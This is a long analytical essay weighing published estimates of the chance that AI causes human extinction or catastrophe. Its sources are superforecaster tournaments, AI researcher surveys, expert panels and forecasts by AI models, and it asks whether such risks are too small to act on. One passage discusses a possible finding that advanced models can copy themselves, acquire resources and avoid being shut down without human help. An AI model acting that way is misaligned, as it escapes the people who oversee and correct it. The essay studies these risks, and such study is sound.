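The superforecasters' median changes a good deal depending on who is included. The median tournament forecast was 0.38% among all 88 superforecasters, but 0.225% among the 78 who answered a follow-up survey. Leaving out ten people could lower the median by two-fifths only if the forecasts near the middle were far apart, so the superforecasters did not cluster around 0.38%.

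The participants who did best at reciprocal scoring, which measures how well people predict others' answers, gave even lower estimates of the chance of AI extinction by 2100. The median was 0.088%, or about one in 1,100, among the top fifth of superforecasters (16 people). It was 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts (only five people), compared with 3% for all the AI experts. If people who are better at predicting others' answers are also better at predicting the world, the superforecasters' overall median of 0.38% is about four times too high.

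However, superforecasters did better at reciprocal scoring only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community and have spent years discussing forecasts with each other, so they may have known what their colleagues would say. The top scorers also gave 1.82% for AI catastrophe by 2100, only slightly below the 2.13% of superforecasters generally. They differed from the rest mostly over whether an AI disaster would kill nearly everyone.

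| Group | AI extinction by 2100 | One in N | Compared with one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 88 superforecasters | 0.38% | 263 | 3,800 times |
| The 78 who answered the later survey | 0.225% | 444 | 2,250 times |
| The 16 best at reciprocal scoring | 0.088% | 1,136 | 880 times |

Even the lowest median in the table is nearly nine times Buffon's limit of one in 10,000. The choice of superforecasters changes the median by a factor of four, but it stays above the serious cut-offs, at least for the century as a whole. The medians may also depend on the question format, since a change of format lowered the public's answers and nobody tried it on the superforecasters. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, conceded in an interview that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" and said that the true figures could be higher or lower (Rodriguez and Harris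 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

The follow-up survey suggests that the low figure partly reflects doubt that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive by 2070. The organisers defined AGI as cheap AI that either can fully replace human labour or transforms the economy as profoundly. When asked to assume it had arrived by 2070, the superforecasters raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and their median for extinction by 2200 was 3%. The AI experts' median for 2100 rose from 2% to 6%.

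In the same survey, the median superforecaster put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 13%. If the medians are treated as one person's estimates, multiplying 13% by 1% gives 0.13%, more than half of the 0.225%. That leaves about 0.1% for futures in which AGI comes later or never. A large part of the superforecasters' low estimate therefore came from their belief that AGI was unlikely before 2070. Someone who accepts their judgement about the danger but thinks AGI is nearly certain by then would put the chance of extinction at about 1%.

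The experts' 3% also has problems. A commenter on the institute's announcement quoted the full report's finding that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The effective altruism movement has long worried about AI. Another commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed for months may have been unusually interested in catastrophic risks.

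### What the participants would pay for

The organisers asked all participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion among different risks. The $50 billion question assumed that nobody was yet spending anything on preventing catastrophes. Before the tournament, both groups gave AI the largest share of each resource. They did so again afterwards, except that superforecasters put nuclear risk first and AI second for the $50 billion.

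Hadshar suggests that superforecasters saw AI as underfunded at the margin, even though they thought nuclear risk deserved more money in total. In any case, people who gave 0.38% did not regard that probability as too small to act on. This is some evidence for the reply, because defenders cite these same forecasters, who had spent months on the subject.

The rankings are weaker evidence than they first appear, because the organisers had already decided that the money would go to reducing catastrophic risks. Participants were choosing between AI, nuclear weapons and similar dangers, not between AI and, say, malaria nets. A person who thinks all these risks are Pascalian could still rank AI first among them. The rankings show only that superforecasters didn't think AI a sillier thing to worry about than the other dangers on the list.

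### The 2025 accuracy check

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers by mid-2025. Its analysis of them gives early evidence on whether superforecasters earned the trust that defenders place in them.

They did badly on AI. Four of the questions concerned AI progress, three of them about scores on standard tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions across many academic subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension of long passages). The fourth concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

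| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, superforecasters more so than experts. The superforecasters' median date for AI winning an Olympiad gold medal was 2035, compared with 2030 for the experts.

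These four results favour the experts' picture of AI by a factor of between about 2.5 and 65, probably nearer the lower end. The higher figure comes from multiplying the probabilities in each column, which assumes that the results are independent. They are far from independent, because the unexpectedly fast improvement of language models is behind all four. Counting them as a single observation gives the lower figure.

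Across all 38 questions, though, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The experts' forecasts were better on AI but worse on other topics. For example, both groups were too optimistic about green technology, especially the experts. In 2024, machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes, whereas the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. A forecaster who generally expects the world to change slowly would do better on carbon capture but worse on AI.

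Both groups beat a sample of educated members of the public by a wide margin. However, individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule. The simple rules were hard to beat partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

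Accuracy on these questions had almost no relation to beliefs about long-term risk, and this is the result that bears most directly on the 0.38% figure. The institute sorted participants into quarters by accuracy and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This weakens an argument that defenders often make, or at least imply, when they quote superforecasters, which is that people with a proven record have looked at the question and still won't go below a few tenths of one percent. That record consists mostly of questions that people could check within two years. On the tournament's own questions, the superforecasters were no more accurate than the experts, and the more accurate forecasters did not lean toward any particular view of the risk. But this doesn't help a critic who wants to dismiss the figure,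 because it also gives no reason to think that people with lower estimates are better forecasters. With only 38 answers, most of them unrelated to AI, the check could also have missed a real connection between accuracy and views of the risk.

The superforecasters' errors on AI suggest that their dates for advanced AI were too late, and they themselves think an earlier date raises the risk. Their 0.38% estimate should therefore be higher, though probably not above the 1% they gave on the assumption of AGI by 2070. We can't tell from these errors whether that 1% is right, because a forecaster can be wrong about how fast AI will improve and still be right that it won't kill everyone.

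The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. On one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, and the experts gave 9%.

### Why neither side persuaded the other

Few participants changed their minds during the tournament, although the organisers paid them to persuade each other. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say this would be puzzling if participants were carefully weighing clues about a distant future, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when they can't be embarrassed by being proved wrong. The most worried participants made extreme long-run forecasts about AI but not extreme short-run ones, and they overestimated how worried other people were.

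The institute also found that people who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and pandemics. Some of the disagreement about AI is therefore probably about how fragile the world is.

Participants gave more mundane explanations in comments on the announcement. One recalled that a single early forecast took him about 90 minutes and that his teammates' feedback often took over a week to arrive, by which time he had forgotten the details. His team was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another had wanted to set up calls to discuss the disagreements in more depth. The superforecasters' low estimates may therefore have survived only because nobody had properly challenged them.

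### Eleven skeptics and eleven worried researchers

The institute tested that possibility in April and May 2023 with an *adversarial collaboration*, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 skeptics and 11 people concerned about AI, as they report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts from the tournament who had all put AI extinction by 2100 below 1% and argued their case well. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

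Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics read essays on AI risk, and most attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Pairs from opposite groups held about 35 moderated video calls, in which each person had to summarise the other's view.

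All of them forecast the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The organisers defined this more narrowly than most writers do, as extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, either the population stayed below one million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year. An AI-run tyranny over billions of people would not have counted, so the skeptics' answers are closer to extinction forecasts than the term "existential catastrophe" suggests.

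| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Mean at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 23.8% |

The gap narrowed by about five percentage points, nearly all of it because concerned participants lowered their forecasts. Three of the six who did so cited the reaction of governments and the public to recent AI progress, not anything a skeptic had said. Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them. (A sixth went up only to correct a typing error.)

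The organisers concluded that poor engagement was not the main reason for the disagreement. In a survey at the end, each group described the other's arguments much as the other group did. Skeptics said that many things would have to go wrong in a short time and that killing everyone is hard, and the concerned participants gave the same account of the skeptics' view. However, a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the skeptics' account of the concerned group's case left out its argument that survival also requires many things to go right.

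The 0.12% figure helps defenders of the reply because these skeptics had heard the arguments and thought about them. But the organisers chose them for giving low answers. If a researcher recruits 11 people who have all said less than 1%, their median will be less than 1%, so the figure is no evidence about what informed people in general believe. It is evidence that a group of thoughtful doubters, after about 80 hours each on the question, stayed at around one in 800 and did not drift towards one in a million.

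### Where the skeptics agree with the people who worry

Although their headline figures differed, the two groups gave similar odds that there would be "powerful AI" by 2100. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The organisers defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains.

Faster AI progress would not necessarily raise the invited skeptics' estimates. For superforecasters in general, much of the low figure came from doubt that AGI would arrive by 2070. The invited skeptics expected something like AGI within the century and still gave 0.12%, though the definitions differ and some skeptics argued that a long tail of tasks would still require humans. Their doubt was about what would happen after powerful AI arrived. They expected it to take much longer to gain control of events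 than the concerned participants did. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median skeptic said 2450 and the median concerned participant said 2045.

The disagreement is much smaller over a longer period. The organisers asked how likely it was that one of three things would happen in the next thousand years: AI causing extinction, misaligned AI halving the population, or AI causing a collapse in human well-being. The skeptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. If the skeptics' 30% were spread evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3 percentage points would fall before 2100. They probably expected more of the risk to come later, but they still combined a low estimate for extinction this century with a high one for serious harm eventually. A good part of the gap between the two groups therefore comes from the date in the question.

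The two groups also differed less over mass death than over extinction. The skeptics' median probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 was 1%, and the concerned group's was 32%. The skeptics thought such an event about eight times as likely as an existential catastrophe. With eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of losing 60% of them comes to 48 million expected deaths.

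Several skeptics said they did not regard such numbers as negligible. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another argued that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity call for the same policy response, because both are far too high. A third described the risk as low at first sight but much too high given the stakes. Critics object to this last kind of reasoning, in which high stakes make up for a low probability. But the skeptic applied it to a risk well above those in Pascal's mugging, and at such probabilities most people reason the same way about fire and flood.

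The remaining disagreement seems to be about how to reason. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from what has often happened to less intelligent species, such as the large mammals of most continents, after humans arrived. They also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, which the skeptics considered a poor guide to the future.

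Commenters on the institute's summary disagreed about how to interpret this. One suggested that people who predict a break with the past have to rely on theory, because precedent is against them. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that an argument's failure to persuade a group of smart people with good predictive records is strong evidence against it. The reply is a fair objection to an estimate of 20%, but it doesn't support one far below the skeptics' own.

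### What would change the skeptics' minds

The organisers wanted *cruxes*, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would shift people's estimates for 2100. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas and forecast the most promising. The best crux would close, on average, only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, which take up much of the public debate, were weak cruxes. So the test scores and Olympiad results that surprised the superforecasters were probably not the kind of evidence that would change the skeptics' minds.

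Part of the reason is that a coherent forecaster's current probability has to equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. A skeptic who now says 0.1% therefore cannot think she has more than a one-in-ten chance of later raising her estimate to 1% or above, because a one-in-ten chance of a 1% estimate already adds 0.1% to the average.

Still, one question stood out for both groups, which was whether METR (formerly ARC Evals), which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would conclude by 2030 that the most advanced models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down without human help. Karger said in his interview with Rodriguez and Harris that such a finding would raise the skeptics' estimate from 0.1% to 1%. The skeptics gave the finding only about a 1% chance. They tended to discount theoretical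 arguments but were ready to respond to a demonstration.

Most of the crux questions stay open until 2030. In August 2025 METR judged OpenAI's GPT-5 unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk through this kind of uncontrolled replication, but models have become far more capable since, so that judgement is a poor guide to what evaluators will find next. Another crux for the concerned group was whether major powers would fight an official war lasting at least a year, which the group thought might set off a race to build AI, but no such war has begun.

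The skeptics' answers also limit how far this evidence could move them. If they start at 0.1% and see a 1% chance of the METR finding, which would raise their estimate to 1%, then its absence should lower their estimate to about 0.09%. Either way, their estimate would still be at least 900 times one in a million.

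## What AI researchers and expert panels estimate

Superforecasters usually know little about AI, so defenders of the reply also cite AI researchers. The usual figure is 5%, the median in surveys of these researchers, which is 13 times the superforecasters' 0.38%. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because the survey question covered more than extinction and most of the researchers who received it did not answer. Newer estimates from 2026, from a standing panel of experts, a large group of risk specialists and four AI models, range from 0.08% to more than 10%, largely because they concern different disasters and different dates.

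### What machine-learning authors answered

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveys people who have recently published at the leading machine-learning venues. In the summer of 2022 it contacted authors from two conferences, and 738 (about 17%) replied. In October 2023 its invitations reached 18,459 authors from five conferences and a journal, and 2,778 (15%) replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the 2023 results, and Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published a journal version covering both surveys in October 2025.

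Each respondent received one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Nearly everyone also answered a broader question. It told them to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of the worst. The 2023 answers were:

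| Question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances, no date | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The same, from human inability to control AI, no date | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Extremely bad long-run outcome | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

The means are well above the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. When the question gave no date, at least a quarter put the probability at 19% or more. Someone who didn't know which researcher to believe and weighted every answer equally would use the mean, which is 14.4% for the next 100 years, almost three times the median.

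In the 2023 survey, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance, depending on the version of the question. People often repeated that year that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction from a failure to control AI, but that claim came from the 2022 survey, in which only 162 people answered the question. The 2023 survey found the same median with four times as many answers, so the small sample had not distorted the median. On the broader question about extremely bad outcomes, the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%.

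The answers are not fully consistent. In both years, researchers gave a median probability of 10% that humanity would be destroyed or disempowered through losing control of AI, but only 5% that this would happen through AI advances in general. These medians can't both be right, because losing control is only one of the ways in which AI could cause that outcome. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves. The forecasts of when AI will surpass people were even less consistent. Researchers who considered all tasks gave a 50% chance by 2047, while those who considered all occupations put that date at 2116. Grace and colleagues count such differences as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts.

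The most important limitation of the 5% estimate is that it covers disempowerment as well as extinction. Grace, in an *FAQ* on the survey's methods, says her team added disempowerment to include outcomes that would effectively end humanity's story without killing everyone. She concedes that respondents may have put only a small part of their probability on literal extinction, since some wrote about other risks in their comments. If the median researcher thinks one in 13 of these disasters would be an extinction, then 5% for the whole category implies 0.38% for extinction, the same as the superforecasters' figure. The survey contains no information about the true ratio, so it cannot show that AI researchers and superforecasters disagree about extinction.

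In the 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from AI more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. About 70% of all respondents wanted society to give safety research a higher priority. But when the survey described the alignment problem and asked how valuable it was to work on it today, respondents generally did not rate it above other problems in AI. They may have thought the work could wait, but a critic could fairly suspect that a 5% chance of disaster written down in a survey had little influence on what they thought worth doing.

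### Who replied and who declined

Of the invited researchers, 85% did not answer the survey, so the median for the whole group depends mostly on their unknown views. Critics of the survey suspect that researchers who find the subject silly stayed away. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because he thought they presupposed an existential threat.

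At least 64% of those who answered the broader question gave extremely bad outcomes a probability above zero. For the median of everyone invited to be zero, more than half of those who declined would have had to answer zero, compared with at most 36% of those who replied. That difference is sizeable but conceivable. Even if everyone who declined would have answered zero, about 6 to 8% of the invited researchers would still have given extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 10%.

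Grace gives several reasons to think that the real difference was small:

- The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and offered $50.
- About 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end, so few left in protest when the survey turned to extinction.
- Only about 10% said that the social impact of smarter-than-human machines was a particular interest of theirs, which caps the share of committed safety researchers.
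- Respondents who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little" also gave a median of 5%.

The last point is the strongest, because people who have hardly thought about a topic are unlikely to have answered a survey to promote it. It does not apply to people who, like Dietterich, refused because they disliked the questions. Grace added a link in the 2024 wave that let people explain why they were declining. Only 12 used it, and two mentioned the consequences they expected such research to have. She wrote the *FAQ* before publishing the other results of that wave. Low participation by particular groups probably had little effect. Women answered at two-thirds of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes, but only about a tenth of those invited were women. Researchers who had studied in Asia also answered less often, and their median estimate for extinction or disempowerment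 was higher, at 10%.

People who choose to attend an event about AI risk can give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a near-copy of the AI Impacts question to people attending an event at Harvard. Before the event began, their median answer was in the 40–60% range, about ten times the AI Impacts median. The event took place two years after the AI Impacts survey and the wording differed slightly, but the gap is probably mainly because people who worry about AI risk go to events about it. AI Impacts avoided this by choosing names from lists of publications and hiding the topic.

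So 5% is probably a fair summary of what AI researchers would have answered in 2023, but it may not be a good forecast. Respondents spent about 15 minutes on the whole survey, whereas the invited skeptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration typically spent 80 hours. The respondents are experts on AI but not on forecasting, and they underestimated the pace of their own field. In 2023 they expected AI to need about 22 years to prove theorems that the top mathematics journals would publish, and it did so within three.

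Some researchers think surveys shouldn't ask for a probability. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team concludes that existential threat is not the main worry for most of them. Only about 4% of those invited responded, so the results are more exposed to non-response bias than those of AI Impacts. The two surveys' findings are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 5% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. Answers to the open question therefore can't show that researchers consider a catastrophe negligibly improbable.

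Opinion may have moved since the 2023 survey, in which only 35% of respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future and 38% preferred faster progress. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (November 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. The questions and samples differ, though, and support for a slowdown doesn't show how likely people think a catastrophe is. They may be worried about jobs, or think that even a 1% risk is too high.

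### A standing panel of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members answer a new batch of questions about AI every month. They include leading AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Members sign up to forecast AI in general, from robotics to electricity use, so they are less likely to have joined out of worry about extinction than people who answer a one-off survey on the subject. But the institute picked them, and they were willing to make forecasts every month, which most experts are not.

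The ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and included the institute's usual question on AI catastrophe, the death of more than 10% of people within five years. It asked for the probability in general and also on the assumption of slow or rapid progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is no more than a capable assistant to human workers by then. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' medians for the two scenarios, and the institute published the general figures later:

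| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute says rapid progress increases the risk roughly fivefold. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase by 2030 is more than twelvefold. The larger increase makes sense if a disaster in the next four years would require AI far more capable than an assistant.

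The slow scenario bears most directly on the Pascal's mugging charge, because many critics doubt that AI will become powerful soon. Even assuming that AI remains an assistant until 2030, the experts gave a 2% chance of AI catastrophe by 2100, which implies at least 16 million expected deaths. Someone who is sure that progress will be slow this decade can therefore still hold that the risk over the century is far above any serious Pascalian threshold. However, the scenario ends in 2030, and the 2% includes whatever AI might become in the 70 years after that, so someone who thinks AI will never get much beyond an assistant would need to give a lower figure.

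These estimates are for catastrophe, and nobody on the panel estimated extinction in this wave. For a rough conversion, we can use the ratio between the superforecasters' 2022 medians, which were 0.38% for extinction and 2.13% for catastrophe. Applied to the LEAP experts' estimates, it gives about a 0.9% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, or 0.36% if progress is slow. For 2030, the superforecasters thought that only one catastrophe in 100 would mean extinction, which would turn the experts' 0.3% into one in 33,000. The conversion applies one group's beliefs to another group's numbers, so it can only indicate the scale. It does suggest that the two groups are not very far apart when they estimate the same outcome, with the experts two or three times higher over the century.

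The institute's post on the wave gives the catastrophe medians for experts only, but it includes superforecasters' answers on a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Their median was 70%, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. Superforecasters and experts both thought the most likely causes were cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure. Superforecasters' low estimates of extinction therefore don't come from a general belief that AI is harmless.

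The experts estimated a 10% chance that, by 2100, a catastrophe of any kind would kill more than 10% of people within five years, twice their estimate for AI alone. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of this risk to AI if AI progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow.

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because governments and societies would have less time to adapt. They disagreed over whether a disaster would kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller accidents to come first and frighten governments into acting. That disagreement is as much about politics as technology, and expertise in machine learning gives no special insight into it.

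The panel's record on AI progress is already a reason for caution. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes an earlier wave, in which AI matched the experts' 2030 forecast for a coding benchmark soon after the survey closed. If experts underestimate the speed of AI progress but are right about how risk depends on it, their risk estimate should be closer to the table's rapid row than to its general one.

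### A study with a wider definition of catastrophe

In a study published in June 2026, a panel of 272 experts gave estimates that look much more alarming than any of these. They judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if organisations and governments add no new safeguards. The LEAP experts, surveyed around the time that study came out, put the chance of AI catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.3%.

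The explanation is mostly the definition of catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) included any event that caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democratic norms or of privacy. LEAP required about 800 times as many deaths. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion in damage in 2005 without threatening human survival. A respondent could therefore give 10% to a catastrophe from false information or power centralisation without expecting many deaths.

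On a similar scale of harm, the two panels are much closer. LEAP experts gave a 62% chance by 2050 of an event that killed 50 people or cost $100 billion, and, supposing that one happened, a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying these gives about 16% by 2031, in the same range as the figures from the 272 experts. (LEAP's threshold for deaths is far lower, so the match is only loose.)

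The study ran for three rounds in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer the same questions in each round and can revise their answers after learning what the rest of the group thinks. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the participants came from 37 countries and from academia, industry, government and civil society. They included staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes and people who manage AI risk in large companies. These participants know the risks well, but many have made a career of taking them seriously, and people who think the risks are overblown had little reason to complete three rounds.

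The format may also have raised the numbers. For each risk, participants spread their probability over a five-point scale of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, so anyone who had no view and spread it evenly would put 20% on catastrophe. The published figures are means, which a few high answers can raise. The risks also clearly overlap, since a single cyberattack could count under several headings, so the figures should not be added together or treated as independent. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the probability of at least one catastrophe within five years would be 85%, but the experts need not have believed anything so extreme.

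The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* also reports estimates for a scenario in which governments and companies make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The estimated chance of catastrophe stayed above 5% for all 24 risks and above 10% for five of them, including dangerous capabilities and the use of AI in weapons and cyberattacks. The initiative argues that such probabilities would be intolerable under most risk-governance frameworks.

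The study has limited bearing on the dispute over Pascal's mugging. It is good evidence that specialists do not regard serious harm from AI as a remote possibility, but it does not estimate the probability of extinction. Defenders who quote its 10% beside the superforecasters' 0.38% are comparing the probability of a disaster on the scale of a bad hurricane with the probability of human extinction.

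### Forecasts by AI models

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began to publish risk forecasts made entirely by AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) explains the method. Four leading models each forecast the same outcomes, and the institute takes the median. At the launch the models were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro, from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, from Anthropic. For AI catastrophe, the medians on 10 September were:

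| Horizon | Four AI models | LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | – |
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The models thus gave higher estimates than the experts at every date both considered. The relative gap was widest for 2050, where the models' median of 6% was three times the experts'. The models also estimated more risk from other causes, and their median for a catastrophe of any kind by 2100 was 19%, against the experts' 10%. For 2050 the individual models ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median implies that the other two gave at least 4.5%, so only Opus 5 was at the low end.

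The main reason to trust these forecasts is that AI models have become good at forecasting. In July 2026 a model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's own test of forecasting accuracy. The institute can also ask models about many outcomes and dates, and repeat the questions whenever the news changes. When each model assumed that AI would be more capable in six months than it had predicted (the 75th percentile of its own forecast), its estimated probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.4.

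That case is weaker for catastrophes than for ordinary events. Forecasts can be scored only on questions with known answers, and nobody knows yet whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. Among the human participants in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on questions with known answers was almost unrelated to beliefs about long-term risk. If the same holds for AI models, matching superforecasters on the benchmark is no reason to prefer the models' 12.3% to anyone else's estimate.

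The four models' estimates are also not independent of one another. Two companies built the models, and all four were trained on much the same text, which includes decades of argument about AI risk and many published estimates. Their medians are close to those that the AI experts gave in 2022 for the same kind of catastrophe, which were 0.35% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 12% by 2100. The models may have arrived at similar estimates from the evidence, or they may have picked up the earlier numbers in training, and the medians alone can't show which. A critic who thinks that human estimates of AI risk are worthless has no reason to put more trust in estimates from models trained on them.

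### The estimates side by side

The figures below are medians, except those of the 272 experts, which are means. The rows cover several outcomes, none of which is extinction alone, so none can be compared directly with the superforecasters' 0.38%.

| Group | Outcome | Horizon | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 149 AI researchers, 2022 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None given | 5% |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None given | 5% |
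| 655 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 100 years | 5% |
| 661 AI researchers, 2023 | The same, through loss of control | None given | 10% |
| 2,704 AI researchers, 2023 | Extremely bad outcome, if machines surpass people at every task | Long run | 5% |
| 272 risk experts, 2025 | A million deaths, $100 billion in damage or comparable harm | 2030 | At least 10% for each of 18 risks |
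| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI catastrophe | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.3% / 2% / 5% |
| LEAP experts, slow progress | AI catastrophe | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.08% / 1% / 2% |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | AI catastrophe | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 1% / 5% / 10% |
| Four AI models, 2026 | AI catastrophe | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.47% / 6% / 12.3% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% |
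| LEAP superforecasters, 2026 | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 70% |

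## The lowest estimates on record

Some of the superforecasters behind the 0.38% median gave far lower estimates, and several well-known critics have also given estimates. If any of these lower figures is well founded, the reply is wrong about what skeptics think and perhaps about the risk.

### How far apart the superforecasters were

The Forecasting Research Institute published the individual answers from the tournament. Among the 88 superforecasters, the highest answer for AI extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest, excluding answers of exactly zero. Since no answer can exceed 100%, the lowest nonzero answer was at most about one in 100 billion. At least one superforecaster in ten, or about nine people, gave an answer below one in five million. Those answers are well under Lewis's cut-off of one in a million, so some skeptical forecasters do give figures small enough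 to be Pascalian.

An ordinary chart hides this spread. On a line one metre long that runs from 0% to 100%, an answer of 10% is 10 centimetres from the left end and 0.38% is 3.8 millimetres from it. One in a million is a thousandth of a millimetre from the end, and one in 100 billion is about a tenth of an atom's width from it, so both look like zero. A logarithmic scale gives every factor of ten the same width, so the step from 10% to 1% is as wide as the step from one in a million to one in 10 million. The superforecasters' answers cover 11 of these steps. A logarithmic scale also suits this dispute because the proposed cut-offs differ by factors of thousands or trillions. Dividing by ten never reaches zero, so the scale has no place for it, and whoever draws the chart has to put the zeros at an arbitrary point.

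The answers were even more scattered for earlier dates. The superforecasters' median for AI extinction by 2030 was one in a million, but one of them answered 21.9% in the first stage of the tournament. AI experts' answers for 2030 spanned about ten orders of magnitude. The experts agreed more about 2100, with all but two of the 29 answering between one in 1,000 and near certainty.

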